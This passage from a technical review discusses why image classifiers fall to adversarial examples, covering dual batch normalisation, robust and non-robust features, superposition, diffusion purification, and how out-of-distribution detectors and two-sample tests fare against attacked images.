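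### Two kinds of image in one training run

The standard defence against attacks is adversarial training, in which a network learns from images attacked afresh at every step. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained a 152-layer network this way on ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and measured its accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack that aimed for a random wrong class. After training on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, the network labelled 20.9% of the attacked images correctly. Leaving out the clean images raised this to 39.2%, even though the network then had less training data.

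They blamed batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its mean and variance before applying the learned parameters γ and β. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of images.

Batch normalization can go wrong if a batch mixes clean and adversarial images. Suppose a channel averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, with a variance of 1 for each. A half-and-half batch has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, so after rescaling the clean images average −0.71 and the adversarial ones 0.71. The later layers then have to handle both distributions. Rescaling each kind separately would give both a mean of 0.

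Xie and Yuille expected such a gap because detectors, including those of Metzen and Feinman, could separate clean images from adversarial ones. They inferred that the two come from different domains, which became known as the two-domain hypothesis. To test this, they gave the network one set of batch-normalisation layers for clean images and another for adversarial ones, and shared all the other weights. Trained on both kinds of image, the network was 38.3% accurate under attack, almost as accurate as one trained on adversarial images alone. When it used the clean set of layers, it was 79.3% accurate on clean images, slightly better than a network trained only on those images.

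The same technique can also improve accuracy on unaltered images. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which trains a network on clean and adversarial images with separate batch normalisation layers for each, then discards the adversarial layers before testing. AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, from 84.5% to 85.2% on clean ImageNet photographs and from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered but difficult photographs. Earlier attempts to train on adversarial images had usually reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet images, which Xie and colleagues attributed to the mismatch between the two distributions.

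Detectors show that adversarial and clean images have different distributions, but a detectable difference is not necessarily harmful, so inferring a training problem from detectors was a guess. The success of normalising the two kinds of image separately is better evidence of a training problem, although the method may have worked for another reason.

### What separate normalisation separates

A second set of batch-normalisation layers gives each channel a second mean and variance, which describe the data, and a second γ and β, which are weights that the network learns. If the two-domain hypothesis explains the improvement, the improvement should come from the separate means and variances.

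*Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) tested the effects of giving clean and adversarial images separate batch normalisation statistics (means and variances) and separate γ and β. The tests used ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255. When the two kinds of image shared all of these, a ResNet-50's accuracy under attack fell almost to zero by the end of training. With fully separate batch normalisation, it stayed above 34%, and it did just as well when only γ and β were separate.

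Rebuffi and colleagues also tried layer and group normalisation, which calculate the mean and variance within each image and so never mix statistics from clean and adversarial images. If the two-domain account were right, networks using either method should have stayed robust. Both lost their robustness when clean and adversarial images shared γ and β, and regained it when each had its own. Xie and Yuille had found that a network with group normalisation stayed robust after mixed training, with 39.0% accuracy under attack. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their own stronger attack, which succeeds with any wrong label instead of aiming for a random one.

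An even smaller change was enough in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Rebuffi and colleagues gave the network two versions of its classification token, a list of 768 learned numbers that enters alongside the image, and shared the rest of its 86 million parameters. The network reached 83.56% accuracy on clean images with one token and 49.87% under attack with the other. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that clean and adversarial images need very different processing.

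*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* tried all four combinations on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, using the adversarial version of whatever the network kept separate:

| Separate for clean and adversarial images | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.03% | 0.48% |
| Means and variances | 42.96% | 10.64% |
| γ and β | 44.63% | 23.43% |
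| Both | 46.19% | 23.14% |

Separate means and variances for clean and adversarial images help, so the original diagnosis had some basis. But they help less at 16/255, where the two kinds of image should differ more, and at that size separate γ and β are enough to match full separation. The paper suggests that training at 16/255 is simply much harder.

It proposes instead that the network has two tasks, accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack, which compete for the same weights. When the network had one set of normalisation layers but a separate final layer for each task, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 rose from 0.48% to 16.50%. Another version shared every layer between the tasks and added a penalty when the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy differed. This raised accuracy to 23.60%, so a network can learn from both kinds of image with a single set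 of means and variances.

The paper also found a flaw in the plots that had seemed to show two domains. Xie and Yuille had compared the recorded means and variances of 20 channels, and the clean and adversarial values clearly differed. But they had calculated the clean values in a network using the clean γ and β, and the adversarial values in one using the adversarial γ and β. These learned parameters change what later layers receive, whichever images go in. When both kinds of image went through a network with the same γ and β, the two sets of values nearly coincided, so most of the visible gap had come from the parameters.

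### Noise of the same size

The random-noise control tests the explanatory claim more directly, by asking whether a harmless change moves images as far as an attack does. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* used a ResNet-18 trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images:

| Largest change to a pixel value | Accuracy with random noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 94.0% |
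| 8/255 | 92.7% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 86.6% | 0% |

At 16/255, the noise lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 7.4 percentage points, although it shifted the network's means and variances about as far as the attack did.

Means and variances are crude summaries, and a finer measure might show that adversarial images are further from clean images than noisy images are. But other measures also fail to predict the damage. Song and colleagues' PixelCNN, for example, assigned lower probability to noisy images, which were mostly harmless, than to C&W images. To explain the failures by distance, one would need a measure that places the harmful images further out, and evidence that it isn't just another measure of the classifier's mistakes.

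In another test, Xie and Yuille retrained only the batch-normalisation layers. If shifted values are why a network fails on new data, adjusting these layers should help. This helped in only one direction. A network trained only on adversarial images was 62.3% accurate on clean ones, and retraining its batch normalisation on clean images raised this to 73%. A network trained on clean images still had 0% accuracy under attack after they retrained its batch normalisation on adversarial images.

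The network may have improved on the images it was retrained on despite the 0%, because the final attack targeted the retrained network and so produced a new adversarial distribution. Attacks are generally difficult to treat as ordinary distribution shifts because an attacker looks for new errors after every adaptation. In an ordinary shift, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner, the images change once and a network can adapt to them.

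### Perturbations that teach a network about clean images

The best-known rival explanation is that attacks exploit patterns which are perfectly valid in clean images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

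average of y·f(x) > 0,

so that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed perturbation of each image:

average of [the smallest y·f(x + δ) over all allowed δ] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps identify the label on clean images but not under attack. Suppose ear shape averages 0.8 on dogs and −0.8 on cats, and an attacker can move it by at most 0.1. Under attack, it still averages at least 0.7 on dogs and at most −0.7 on cats. A faint texture averages 0.5 on dogs and −0.5 on cats, but the same attacker can move it by 2. The attacker can therefore shift its average to −1.5 on dogs and 1.5 on cats, so that it indicates the wrong animal. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features because both improve its accuracy on clean images.

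To find out whether real attacks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong:

1. Take a clean training image, say of a cat, and choose another class, say "dog".
2. Attack the image, with a small budget, until an ordinary classifier labels it "dog".
3. Save the attacked image with the label "dog", even though a person still sees a cat.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on clean images with correct labels.

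They chose the new class either at random or by a fixed rule. If the class is random, what a person sees in the picture doesn't help predict the label. A fixed rule makes what a person sees misleading. For example, if the rule labels all cats "dog" and all dogs "horse", a network that learned to recognise the visible cats would call every clean cat a dog.

| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean Restricted ImageNet |
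|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, new label chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that had never seen a correctly labelled picture could recognise many clean images using only what the attack had added. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes.

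Training on the classifier's answers to attacked images taught the new network to recognise clean cats and dogs. That shouldn't have happened if the attacks had pushed images into a region where those answers had nothing to do with real cats and dogs. The original classifier had learned a pattern that helps identify real dogs, and the attack added that pattern to a picture of a cat.

The single-image claim could still hold, since no camera may ever take a picture with a cat's shape and a dog's texture. A defender of the explanatory claim could add that training on clean images never teaches a network which pattern to use when shape and texture indicate different classes. The training data do seem to me to lack this information, but that gives the unfamiliar combination a much smaller role in explaining the error. The network misclassifies the picture because it relies on a pattern that an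 attacker can easily change, and it learned to rely on that pattern from images inside the distribution.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that faint robust cues in the attacked images could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a random-label experiment. This objection is weaker against the fixed-rule results, because there each picture's robust features point to the wrong answer.

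Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They started from a randomly chosen image and altered it until an adversarially trained network gave it the same penultimate-layer features as a target image. A classifier trained normally on the altered images had some resistance to attack, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data. But when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), the classifier was only 2.0% accurate under attack at 8/255, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training. They found that the supposedly robust images still contained non-robust features.

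### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

Useful features cannot account for every adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that fools one network while leaving others unaffected. With f as the network under attack, t as the wrong class and y as the correct one, it minimises

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. The first term makes f choose the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten correct. Nakkiran used both this attack and PGD, with a budget of 8/255, to build training sets by the fixed-rule method:

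| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy on clean images after training on the attacked ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The new attack was almost as successful against its target, but another network trained on its images learned nothing useful about clean ones. That network's accuracy of 2.5% is far below chance because it learned from the visible pictures, and 75.9% of the time it gave clean images the wrong label that their class had in training.

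Nakkiran pictures an ordinary perturbation as having two parts. One runs along the data manifold and adds features of the target class, and the other leaves the manifold and looks random. His attack tries to keep only the second part. The resulting "bugs" might therefore best fit the claim that a difference in distribution explains why classifiers fail, because they exploit peculiarities of a single network in directions where the training data didn't constrain it. But the two parts are an illustration, and the experiment measured transfer to other networks, not distance from the manifold.

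Nakkiran's other example points to a different cause, wrong labels in the training data. The classifier must tell almost black images from almost white ones, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and random noise of up to 0.1 on each pixel. A tenth of the training images are mislabelled. A simple classifier can withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 such images until it matched 99.9% of their labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so Nakkiran attributes the fragility to memorising the wrong labels.

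That perturbation is a tenth the size of the largest noise already in the images. It pushes roughly 5% of the pixel values outside their usual range, and an attacker who left those pixels alone would stay within the distribution's support. It therefore seems unlikely that the classifier fails because the images are unfamiliar.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that as long as such features exist, fixing the bugs won't eliminate the vulnerability. They also thought Nakkiran's results supported their account, because the examples that other networks learned nothing from also failed to fool those networks.

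The dispute then became one about proportions. Crawford and colleagues estimate how far a given attack changes useful features by showing the clean image and its attacked copy to four other networks of the same design. Their score is

(difference between the four networks' average outputs on the two images) / (typical difference between clean images of those two classes).

A score near 0 means that the attack has little effect on the other networks, so it exploits a bug in the target. A score of 1 means that it affects them as much as, for example, replacing a clean image of a cat with one of a dog. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of PGD images scored near 0 when the allowed perturbation was small, but most changed useful features when it was larger. There is no sharp boundary between the two kinds, and the method assumes that networks trained from different starting weights learn much the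 same features.

Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them respond to small parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless artefacts. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that truly useful features should also be enough to learn good general-purpose representations.

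### Interference between features

More recent accounts look for the cause in how networks store what they have learned. A layer with a few hundred dimensions may need to represent thousands of features. It can do this through superposition, which assigns features to directions that aren't quite at right angles to one another, so that activating one feature slightly activates others. The strength that the network reads for feature j is

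its own activation + Σ (activation of feature i) × (overlap between the directions of i and j), over all other features i.

In a natural image only a few features are active, so the second part stays small. Suppose feature j overlaps by 0.1 with each of 200 others. If three of them are fully active, with a value of 1, they add only 0.3 to j. An attacker who instead raises all 200 by just 0.05 adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, as much as if feature j itself were fully active. Goodfellow and colleagues argued similarly that many small pixel changes add up, but here the changes are to features inside the network.

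Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and made the networks easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. But some adversarially trained networks resisted attacks better than their level of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

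The researchers couldn't adjust superposition in a real image classifier, so they estimated it using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's values as a combination of a few features. They measured how accurately it could reproduce the layer. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 were easier to reproduce, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for PGD images, but only to 128 for FGSM images. The PGD result fits the theory. The FGSM result suggests that an attack doesn't need to activate many extra features at that stage, although small changes in the strength of existing features could still matter.

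Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the idea to predict what an attack will do. In their simplest network, an encoder matrix W compresses the input into fewer dimensions than there are classes, and a vector w for each class reads out its score. The best perturbation for turning class j into class k is proportional to

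Wᵀ(w_k − w_j).

PGD doesn't use this formula, but the changes it found pointed in nearly the direction the formula predicts, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random directions scored 0.00). When the network had one dimension per class and so didn't need superposition, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples.

The evidence from photographs is weaker. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, Stevinson and colleagues predicted how an attack that turns a truck into a car would affect the scores of the other eight classes. Their predictions correlated with the results at 0.89 when they squeezed the ten classes into two dimensions, but at 0.16 with ten dimensions. Without a bottleneck, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.79, depending on how strongly training pushed the weights towards zero. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for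 adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

Stevinson and colleagues expect these perturbations to generally leave the data manifold, because natural images don't activate features in such combinations. This is the most plausible way so far that a difference in distribution could help explain why classifiers fail. Training keeps interference low for feature combinations that occur in the data, but there is little pressure to keep it low for others, so an attacker who leaves the distribution has more interference to exploit. We still can't predict which unfamiliar images will fool the network from their unfamiliarity alone. In the simple network, a random direction can be just as unfamiliar as the one PGD finds, and we need to know how the features overlap to predict which direction changes the label.

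### Moving images back

If adversarial images cause errors because they lie outside the distribution of clean images, moving them back into it should prevent the errors. Defences that try to do this are called purification, and PixelDefend was an early example. In 2022 Nie and colleagues proposed purifying images with a diffusion model. Their method mixes the image with random noise, as in the model's training, and the model then removes the noise step by step before an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should mask the attacker's small pattern but preserve the main content, and the denoiser should fill in natural detail.

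Nie and colleagues reported better accuracy under attack than adversarial training had achieved, but later evaluations with stronger attacks found lower accuracy. The method is hard to evaluate because each run uses different noise and many denoising steps. An attacker needs to estimate how a change in the input affects the final label through all those steps, averaged over the noise. A poor estimate makes the defence look stronger than it is.

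Purification has some benefit even by the lower estimates, but they don't establish why it helps. In the two-pixel camera example, the attacker fooled the tilted classifier by moving the photograph (0.8, 0.8) to (0.79, 0.81), where the classifier's weighted total is exactly 1, just too low for "bright". Moving the point back to the nearest place on the diagonal restores (0.8, 0.8) and the correct label, which shows that this particular error depended on leaving the diagonal.

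Now leave out that step and just add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each pixel. The total rises above 1 half of the time, so noise alone corrects the error in half of all attempts. Yet it usually carries the point much further from the diagonal than the attack did. The adversarial point lies 0.014 away, while the noise typically moves it by about 0.1 in that direction. (The noise also makes the classifier wrong on the clean photograph 44% of the time, which is why a real defence needs a denoiser or a classifier trained on noisy images.)

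The noise can help in a more systematic way too. Suppose that, over many random draws, adding noise of standard deviation σ to a clean image, denoising it and classifying the result gives the correct label with probability p. If an attacker then moves the image by a Euclidean distance r, the probability of the correct label is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

With p = 0.99, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, this is Φ(0.33), or 63%, so a majority vote over many draws would still be correct. The guarantee comes from the overlap between the noisy versions of the two images. It holds for any denoiser, even one whose output looks nothing like a photograph, and whether the attacked image is on or off the manifold. It doesn't cover every attack, since a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows r to reach 1.7, where the bound is nearly zero. But for small perturbations, the guarantee would protect the classifier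 even if the explanatory claim were false.

Ordinary image changes can also undo attacks, without any model of natural images. Crawford and colleagues applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to CIFAR-10 images attacked at 16/255. The target network had seen such changes in training. Of the images made with Nakkiran's method, 85.7% returned to their correct label, compared with only 4.5% of ordinary PGD images, 95.1% of which kept the attacker's label. Flipping or cropping an adversarial image doesn't purify it in any obvious sense, so recovering the correct label this way mostly shows how fragile the attack was.

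Failures of purification are just as ambiguous if we look only at accuracy. When the classifier mislabels a purified image, the diffusion model may have failed to bring the image back to the distribution of clean images, or it may have produced a natural-looking image that the classifier gets wrong anyway.

Purifying adversarial examples that are already in the distribution could separate the effects. Gilmer and colleagues' errors on the spheres lie exactly on the data, so a method that only returned points to the sphere would not move them. The adversarial letters that Stutz and colleagues made by shifting and rotating ordinary ones would allow a similar test with images. If adding and removing noise corrected those errors as often as it corrected ordinary PGD errors, a return to the distribution could not explain the correction. Another comparison would replace the noise with a direct search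 for the nearest image a generator can produce, as Fawzi and colleagues proposed, and check both how far each image moved and whether the classifier then labeled it correctly.

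## Should adversarial examples be treated as out-of-distribution data?

Adversarial examples meet the textbook definition of one kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) data, but most OOD detectors handle them badly, and many rate them as more normal than clean images. This matters because people who deploy classifiers often add an OOD detector to catch inputs the classifier wasn't trained for, such as an animal missing from its training data. Treating adversarial examples as OOD data suggests that the same detector should catch them too.

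### New objects and new appearances

In a semantic shift, the images show classes that were absent from training, so none of the classifier's labels is correct. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images look different. *DisCoPatch* (2025) describes covariate shift as the same content recorded under different imaging conditions, or corrupted afterwards. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses handwritten digits and textures as examples of semantic shift for a classifier trained on ImageNet. Its examples of covariate shift include ImageNet-C, which contains blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted copies of ImageNet photographs.

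A covariate shift changes how often each image occurs but leaves the probability of each label given the image unchanged. An adversarial perturbation fits this definition because an attacked photograph of a cat still shows a cat. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) lists adversarial perturbations under covariate shift, along with changes in background and camera sensor.

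Fog or a new camera changes an image without regard to the classifier, while an attack is designed to find the small change that hurts a particular classifier most. Nakkiran's attack almost always fooled its target but hardly ever fooled a newly trained network. Both networks had learned from the same photographs, so the attacked images were equally far from the training distribution for both. Being out-of-distribution therefore can't explain why the attack fooled one network so much more often than the other. *TASTE* (2026) classifies attacks as worst-case shifts, separate from new objects and ordinary corruptions.

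A classifier should refuse to label an unfamiliar object, but it should still recognise a cat in fog. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a "full-spectrum" benchmark that counts covariate-shifted images (familiar classes with a changed appearance) as in-distribution, so flagging one is an error. By that standard, an ideal system would label an adversarial image of a cat "cat" without flagging it. Until classifiers can do that reliably, flagging the image is better than confidently mislabelling it.

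Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain about images unlike its training data. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), this improves the detection of most semantic shifts but can significantly reduce accuracy under covariate shift.

### Sixteen OOD detectors under attack

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test of OOD detectors on adversarial images in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*. They took 16 detectors from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that doesn't include attacks. The detectors are post-hoc, meaning they work with an already trained classifier, and the researchers attacked only the classifier.

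The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and masked PGD, which changes one patch of the image by any amount, so the change is visible. For FGSM and PGD, the perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, PGD, DeepFool and masked PGD each succeeded more than 98% of the time, and FGSM 93%.

Besides the AUROC, the team reported FPR95, a common measure in OOD research. FPR95 is the share of adversarial images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of clean images, so lower is better.

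The table gives the AUROC of five of the detectors on ImageNet with the ResNet-50. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate adversarial images as more normal than clean ones.

| What the detector measures | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the winning class | 0.041 | 0.705 | 0.608 | 0.222 |
| Energy, from all the class scores | 0.001 | 0.744 | 0.638 | 0.106 |
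| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.557 | 0.684 | 0.581 | 0.484 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.9995 | 0.529 | 0.492 | 0.900 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.952 | 0.733 | 0.651 | 0.510 |

On PGD, 12 of the 16 detectors had an AUROC of 0.052 or lower. Only the two based on Mahalanobis distance did well, but neither was reliable across attacks. The ordinary version was nearly perfect on PGD but no better than guessing on DeepFool. The later, relative version was no better than guessing on masked PGD.

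The energy score shows how a detector can get PGD backwards. It is

E(x) = −log(sum of e^(score of class c), over all classes c),

and the detector flags high values. Suppose a clean cat gets scores of 8 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "horse". Its energy is −8.0. An unfamiliar object with scores of 2, 1 and 1 has an energy of −2.6, so a threshold between the two catches it. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and may push the cat's scores to 2, 25 and 0. The energy is then −25, which makes the attacked image look more familiar than the clean cat. With the threshold set to accept 95% of clean photographs, the energy detector accepted every PGD image.

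These results support the set-level claim even though the detector failed. Reversing the energy score raises its AUROC to 0.9988, so TV is at least 0.95. A detector that flagged both unusually low and unusually high energies would catch these PGD images, as Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test does with unusually high or low likelihoods. But an attacker could respond by stopping the attack once the energy reached a value typical of clean images.

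DeepFool stops changing an image just past the decision boundary. On ImageNet, none of the 16 detectors had an AUROC above 0.66 on DeepFool images, but on CIFAR-10, the classifier's confidence alone reached 0.87. One likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 classifier was 95% accurate and rarely unsure about a clean image, so an image with nearly equal scores for its top two classes stood out. The ImageNet classifier was 76% accurate and was presumably unsure about many clean images too.

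The Mahalanobis results also vary between studies. On PGD images from CIFAR-10, the ordinary version had an FPR95 of 48%, so it detected 52% of them. Borji's version detected 98% at the same false-alarm rate, also with a ResNet-18. Differences in the attack settings or in how each team fitted the detector may explain the gap.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also found that adversarial images were among the hardest shifts for post-hoc detectors, although its own method did better than the other detectors. The detectors were tuned on semantic shifts, as in the standard benchmark, and this may have put them at a disadvantage on adversarial images.

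Lorenz and colleagues also discuss whether adversarial images count as OOD. Under an existing definition, an in-distribution image remains in-distribution after small changes that preserve its meaning, including adversarial ones. They add the criterion that the classifier's attention must change, which they measure with heatmaps of the regions that influenced its decision. This criterion describes how the classifier reacts more than where the image came from. It also fits DeepFool poorly, since DeepFool changed the label every time but many of its images had heatmaps very similar to those of the originals.

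### When different shifts get the same score

A detector that recognises both attacks and new objects may still be unable to tell them apart. Jaziri and colleagues tested ten detectors, using a network trained on CIFAR-10, on five kinds of altered or unfamiliar image: FGSM examples, mirrored photographs, photographs with about 20% of the area blacked out, butterflies, and handwritten digits.

The average AUROC against clean images ranged from 0.73 to 0.84, but the scores of the five kinds overlapped heavily. The team trained a small network to classify the kind of shift from a single detector's score, and its accuracy was between 32% and 53%, compared with 20% for guessing among five equally common kinds.

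Every detector ranked the image sets in a similar order. FGSM and mirrored images scored closest to clean ones, while butterflies and digits scored as more unusual. This is a problem for the OOD view, because FGSM is an attack and mirroring a photograph is harmless. A threshold low enough to catch most of the FGSM images would probably flag many mirrored photographs too.

The FGSM perturbation of 0.1 was not especially small, at over 12/255 of the brightness range even if pixel values run from −1 to 1. Some of these images may still not have fooled the classifier, since a single FGSM step at 8/255 fooled a CIFAR-10 network only 59% of the time in the 16-detector study. The result would be more informative if all the images had caused errors.

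Jaziri and colleagues also prove that the problem affects any single score. Suppose a grey image's score is the distance of its brightness from 0.5, so images at 0.1 and 0.9 both score 0.4. One shift can replace some of the bright images with dark ones, and another can do the reverse, without changing how often a score of 0.4 occurs. No threshold on this score can distinguish the original data and the two shifted versions from one another. The proof extends this to any score by changing the proportions of images that share a value. It shows that such shifts exist, but not that adversarial examples are among them.

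Their alternative, DISC, adds noise to an image at several levels and uses a diffusion model to remove it. At each level, it compares the noisy and denoised versions on measures such as pixel error, visual structure and texture. A small network trained on these measurements identified the kind of shift correctly 71.3% of the time on CIFAR-10. The same network reached 70.8% with the ten older scores combined, so most of the benefit there came from using many measurements. DISC's lead was much larger on ImageNet, 62% against 34%, but that comparison included no attacked images.

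### A newly collected test set as a control

Two-sample tests have the same problem with whole batches. Their null hypothesis is that the two distributions are exactly equal, so any measurable change counts against it. To measure the effect of a harmless change, *USAD* compares an attack with CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of photographs of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

The experiment used a ResNet-18 and 30 reference sets of 100 clean images, each with 100 batches of 50 images. The adversarial images came from PGD at 4/255. The table lists the two *USAD* statistics separately. The AUROC measures how well each statistic ranks PGD batches above CIFAR-10.1 batches.

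| Statistic | CIFAR-10.1 batches flagged | PGD batches flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the features | 9.75% | 100% | 1.0000 |
| Response to noise | 7.77% | 100% | 0.9996 |

The harmless shift raised false alarms at up to twice the intended rate of 5%, but the attack affected both statistics far more. When the team raised the threshold so that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches triggered an alarm, the spread statistic still flagged 99.93% of PGD batches and the noise statistic flagged 99.57%.

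This is good evidence that the tests respond to more than novelty, at least for this attack. It doesn't show that a threshold suited to CIFAR-10.1 would also avoid flagging images altered by fog, a change of season or a worn lens. Every image in the adversarial batches also came from PGD, which made the batches as easy as possible to detect.

When only a few images in a batch are adversarial, the test flags it only slightly more often than a batch with a harmless shift. In another *USAD* experiment, with PGD at 8/255 and batches of 50, the combined test flagged 65% of batches with five adversarial images and 15% of those with two, compared with 8% to 10% of harmless CIFAR-10.1 batches. Batches of 1,000 helped only partly, as the test flagged 40% of them when one image in twenty was adversarial.

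Larger batches also make harmless differences easier to detect. As a rough illustration, suppose the random error in the estimated difference in spread shrinks with the square root of the number of images, as it does for an ordinary average. Then a shift that triggers 9.75% of tests at the original sizes would trigger about 80% with 20 times as many images in both the batch and the reference set, even though the shift would be no more harmful.

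### Testing for closeness

One remedy is to test whether two distributions are close enough, rather than whether they are equal. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) developed such a test for images in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*. Its null hypothesis is that the distance between the distributions is at most some tolerance t. When t is zero, it becomes the ordinary two-sample test.

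The distance is a rescaled version of MMD. With a kernel that equals 1 for identical images, it is

D = MMD² / (4 − average similarity of two clean images − average similarity of two suspect images).

In the one-number example with ten bins, this is 0.9/(4 − 0.1 − 1), or 0.31. The rescaling gives a larger distance to pairs of tightly clustered distributions, which Zhou and colleagues found easier to tell apart than more spread-out pairs with the same MMD.

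A closeness test can't get its threshold by shuffling the images between batches. Shuffling shows what distances would occur if the distributions were equal, but a closeness test has to allow for distributions that differ by up to t. Using the shuffled values would cause alarms for differences that the user had decided to accept. The test instead flags a batch when

measured D > t + 1.645·s/√m,

where m is the number of images in each set, s measures how much the estimate varies, and 1.645 corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose t is 0.10 and s is 0.5. The threshold is 0.182 with 100 images and 0.108 with 10,000. A harmless shift with a true distance of 0.05 thus becomes less likely to cause an alarm as the batch grows. In an equality test, the same shift would become more likely to cause one.

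Detecting attacks that only just exceed the tolerance takes many images. The sample size that guarantees detection grows as 1/(D − t)², so it quadruples when the gap between D and t halves.

To choose the tolerance t, Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two datasets on which a classifier is known to work acceptably. If no such pair exists, they suggest adding random noise to clean images and using the largest amount that still seems negligible. They tried the first approach on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set. They sorted the 1,000 classes into ten groups by how much a ResNet-50's confidence differed between the two datasets, and set t to the distance for the fourth group. With 150 images, the test flagged groups with smaller differences in confidence about 5% of the time, and groups with larger differences more often.

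They also applied the test to PGD images from CIFAR-10, with budgets from 1/255 to 10/255, and set the tolerance to the distance at 4/255. With sets of 1,500 images, the test could recognise the larger perturbations. This is useful for measuring how far an attack shifts the data, but the tolerance would be a poor setting for a security monitor, because a budget of 4/255 was enough to fool the classifier every time in the AutoAttack experiments on ImageNet.

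A tolerance also lets attackers hide adversarial images among clean ones. If a fraction f of a batch is adversarial, its MMD is f times that of a fully adversarial batch, and its MMD² is f² times as large. A batch that is 10% adversarial therefore has only 1% of the MMD². If that falls within the tolerance, collecting more images won't reveal the attack. An equality test could eventually detect it, but it would also detect every harmless change of similar size. *USAD* leaves a formal closeness test based on its own statistics to future work.

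### One monitor for many faults

Treating adversarial examples as OOD data is practical because a single monitor could watch for dirty lenses, unfamiliar objects and attacks. It would need clean data to define what is normal, but no list or examples of possible faults. The *USAD* control suggests that this can work when an attack is strong and adversarial examples make up most of a batch.

After a harmless but lasting change, such as a hospital replacing its scanner, every later batch comes from the new distribution, and such a monitor raises extra alarms until someone updates its reference images. Updating them automatically would be risky, because attacked images could enter the reference set and become part of the baseline for later comparisons.

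The monitor can also miss attacks that stay near the data, which is why, as *TASTE* notes, methods based on confidence or likelihood struggle with adversarial examples. DeepFool's results on ImageNet are a practical case. The on-manifold letters of Stutz and colleagues are an extreme one, since they are valid letters that a person would read correctly. Attackers can also target the monitor itself. Lorenz and colleagues point out that a slight perturbation can make many OOD detectors accept an unfamiliar image, so treating attacks as another fault to detect doesn't protect the monitor's ability to detect other faults.

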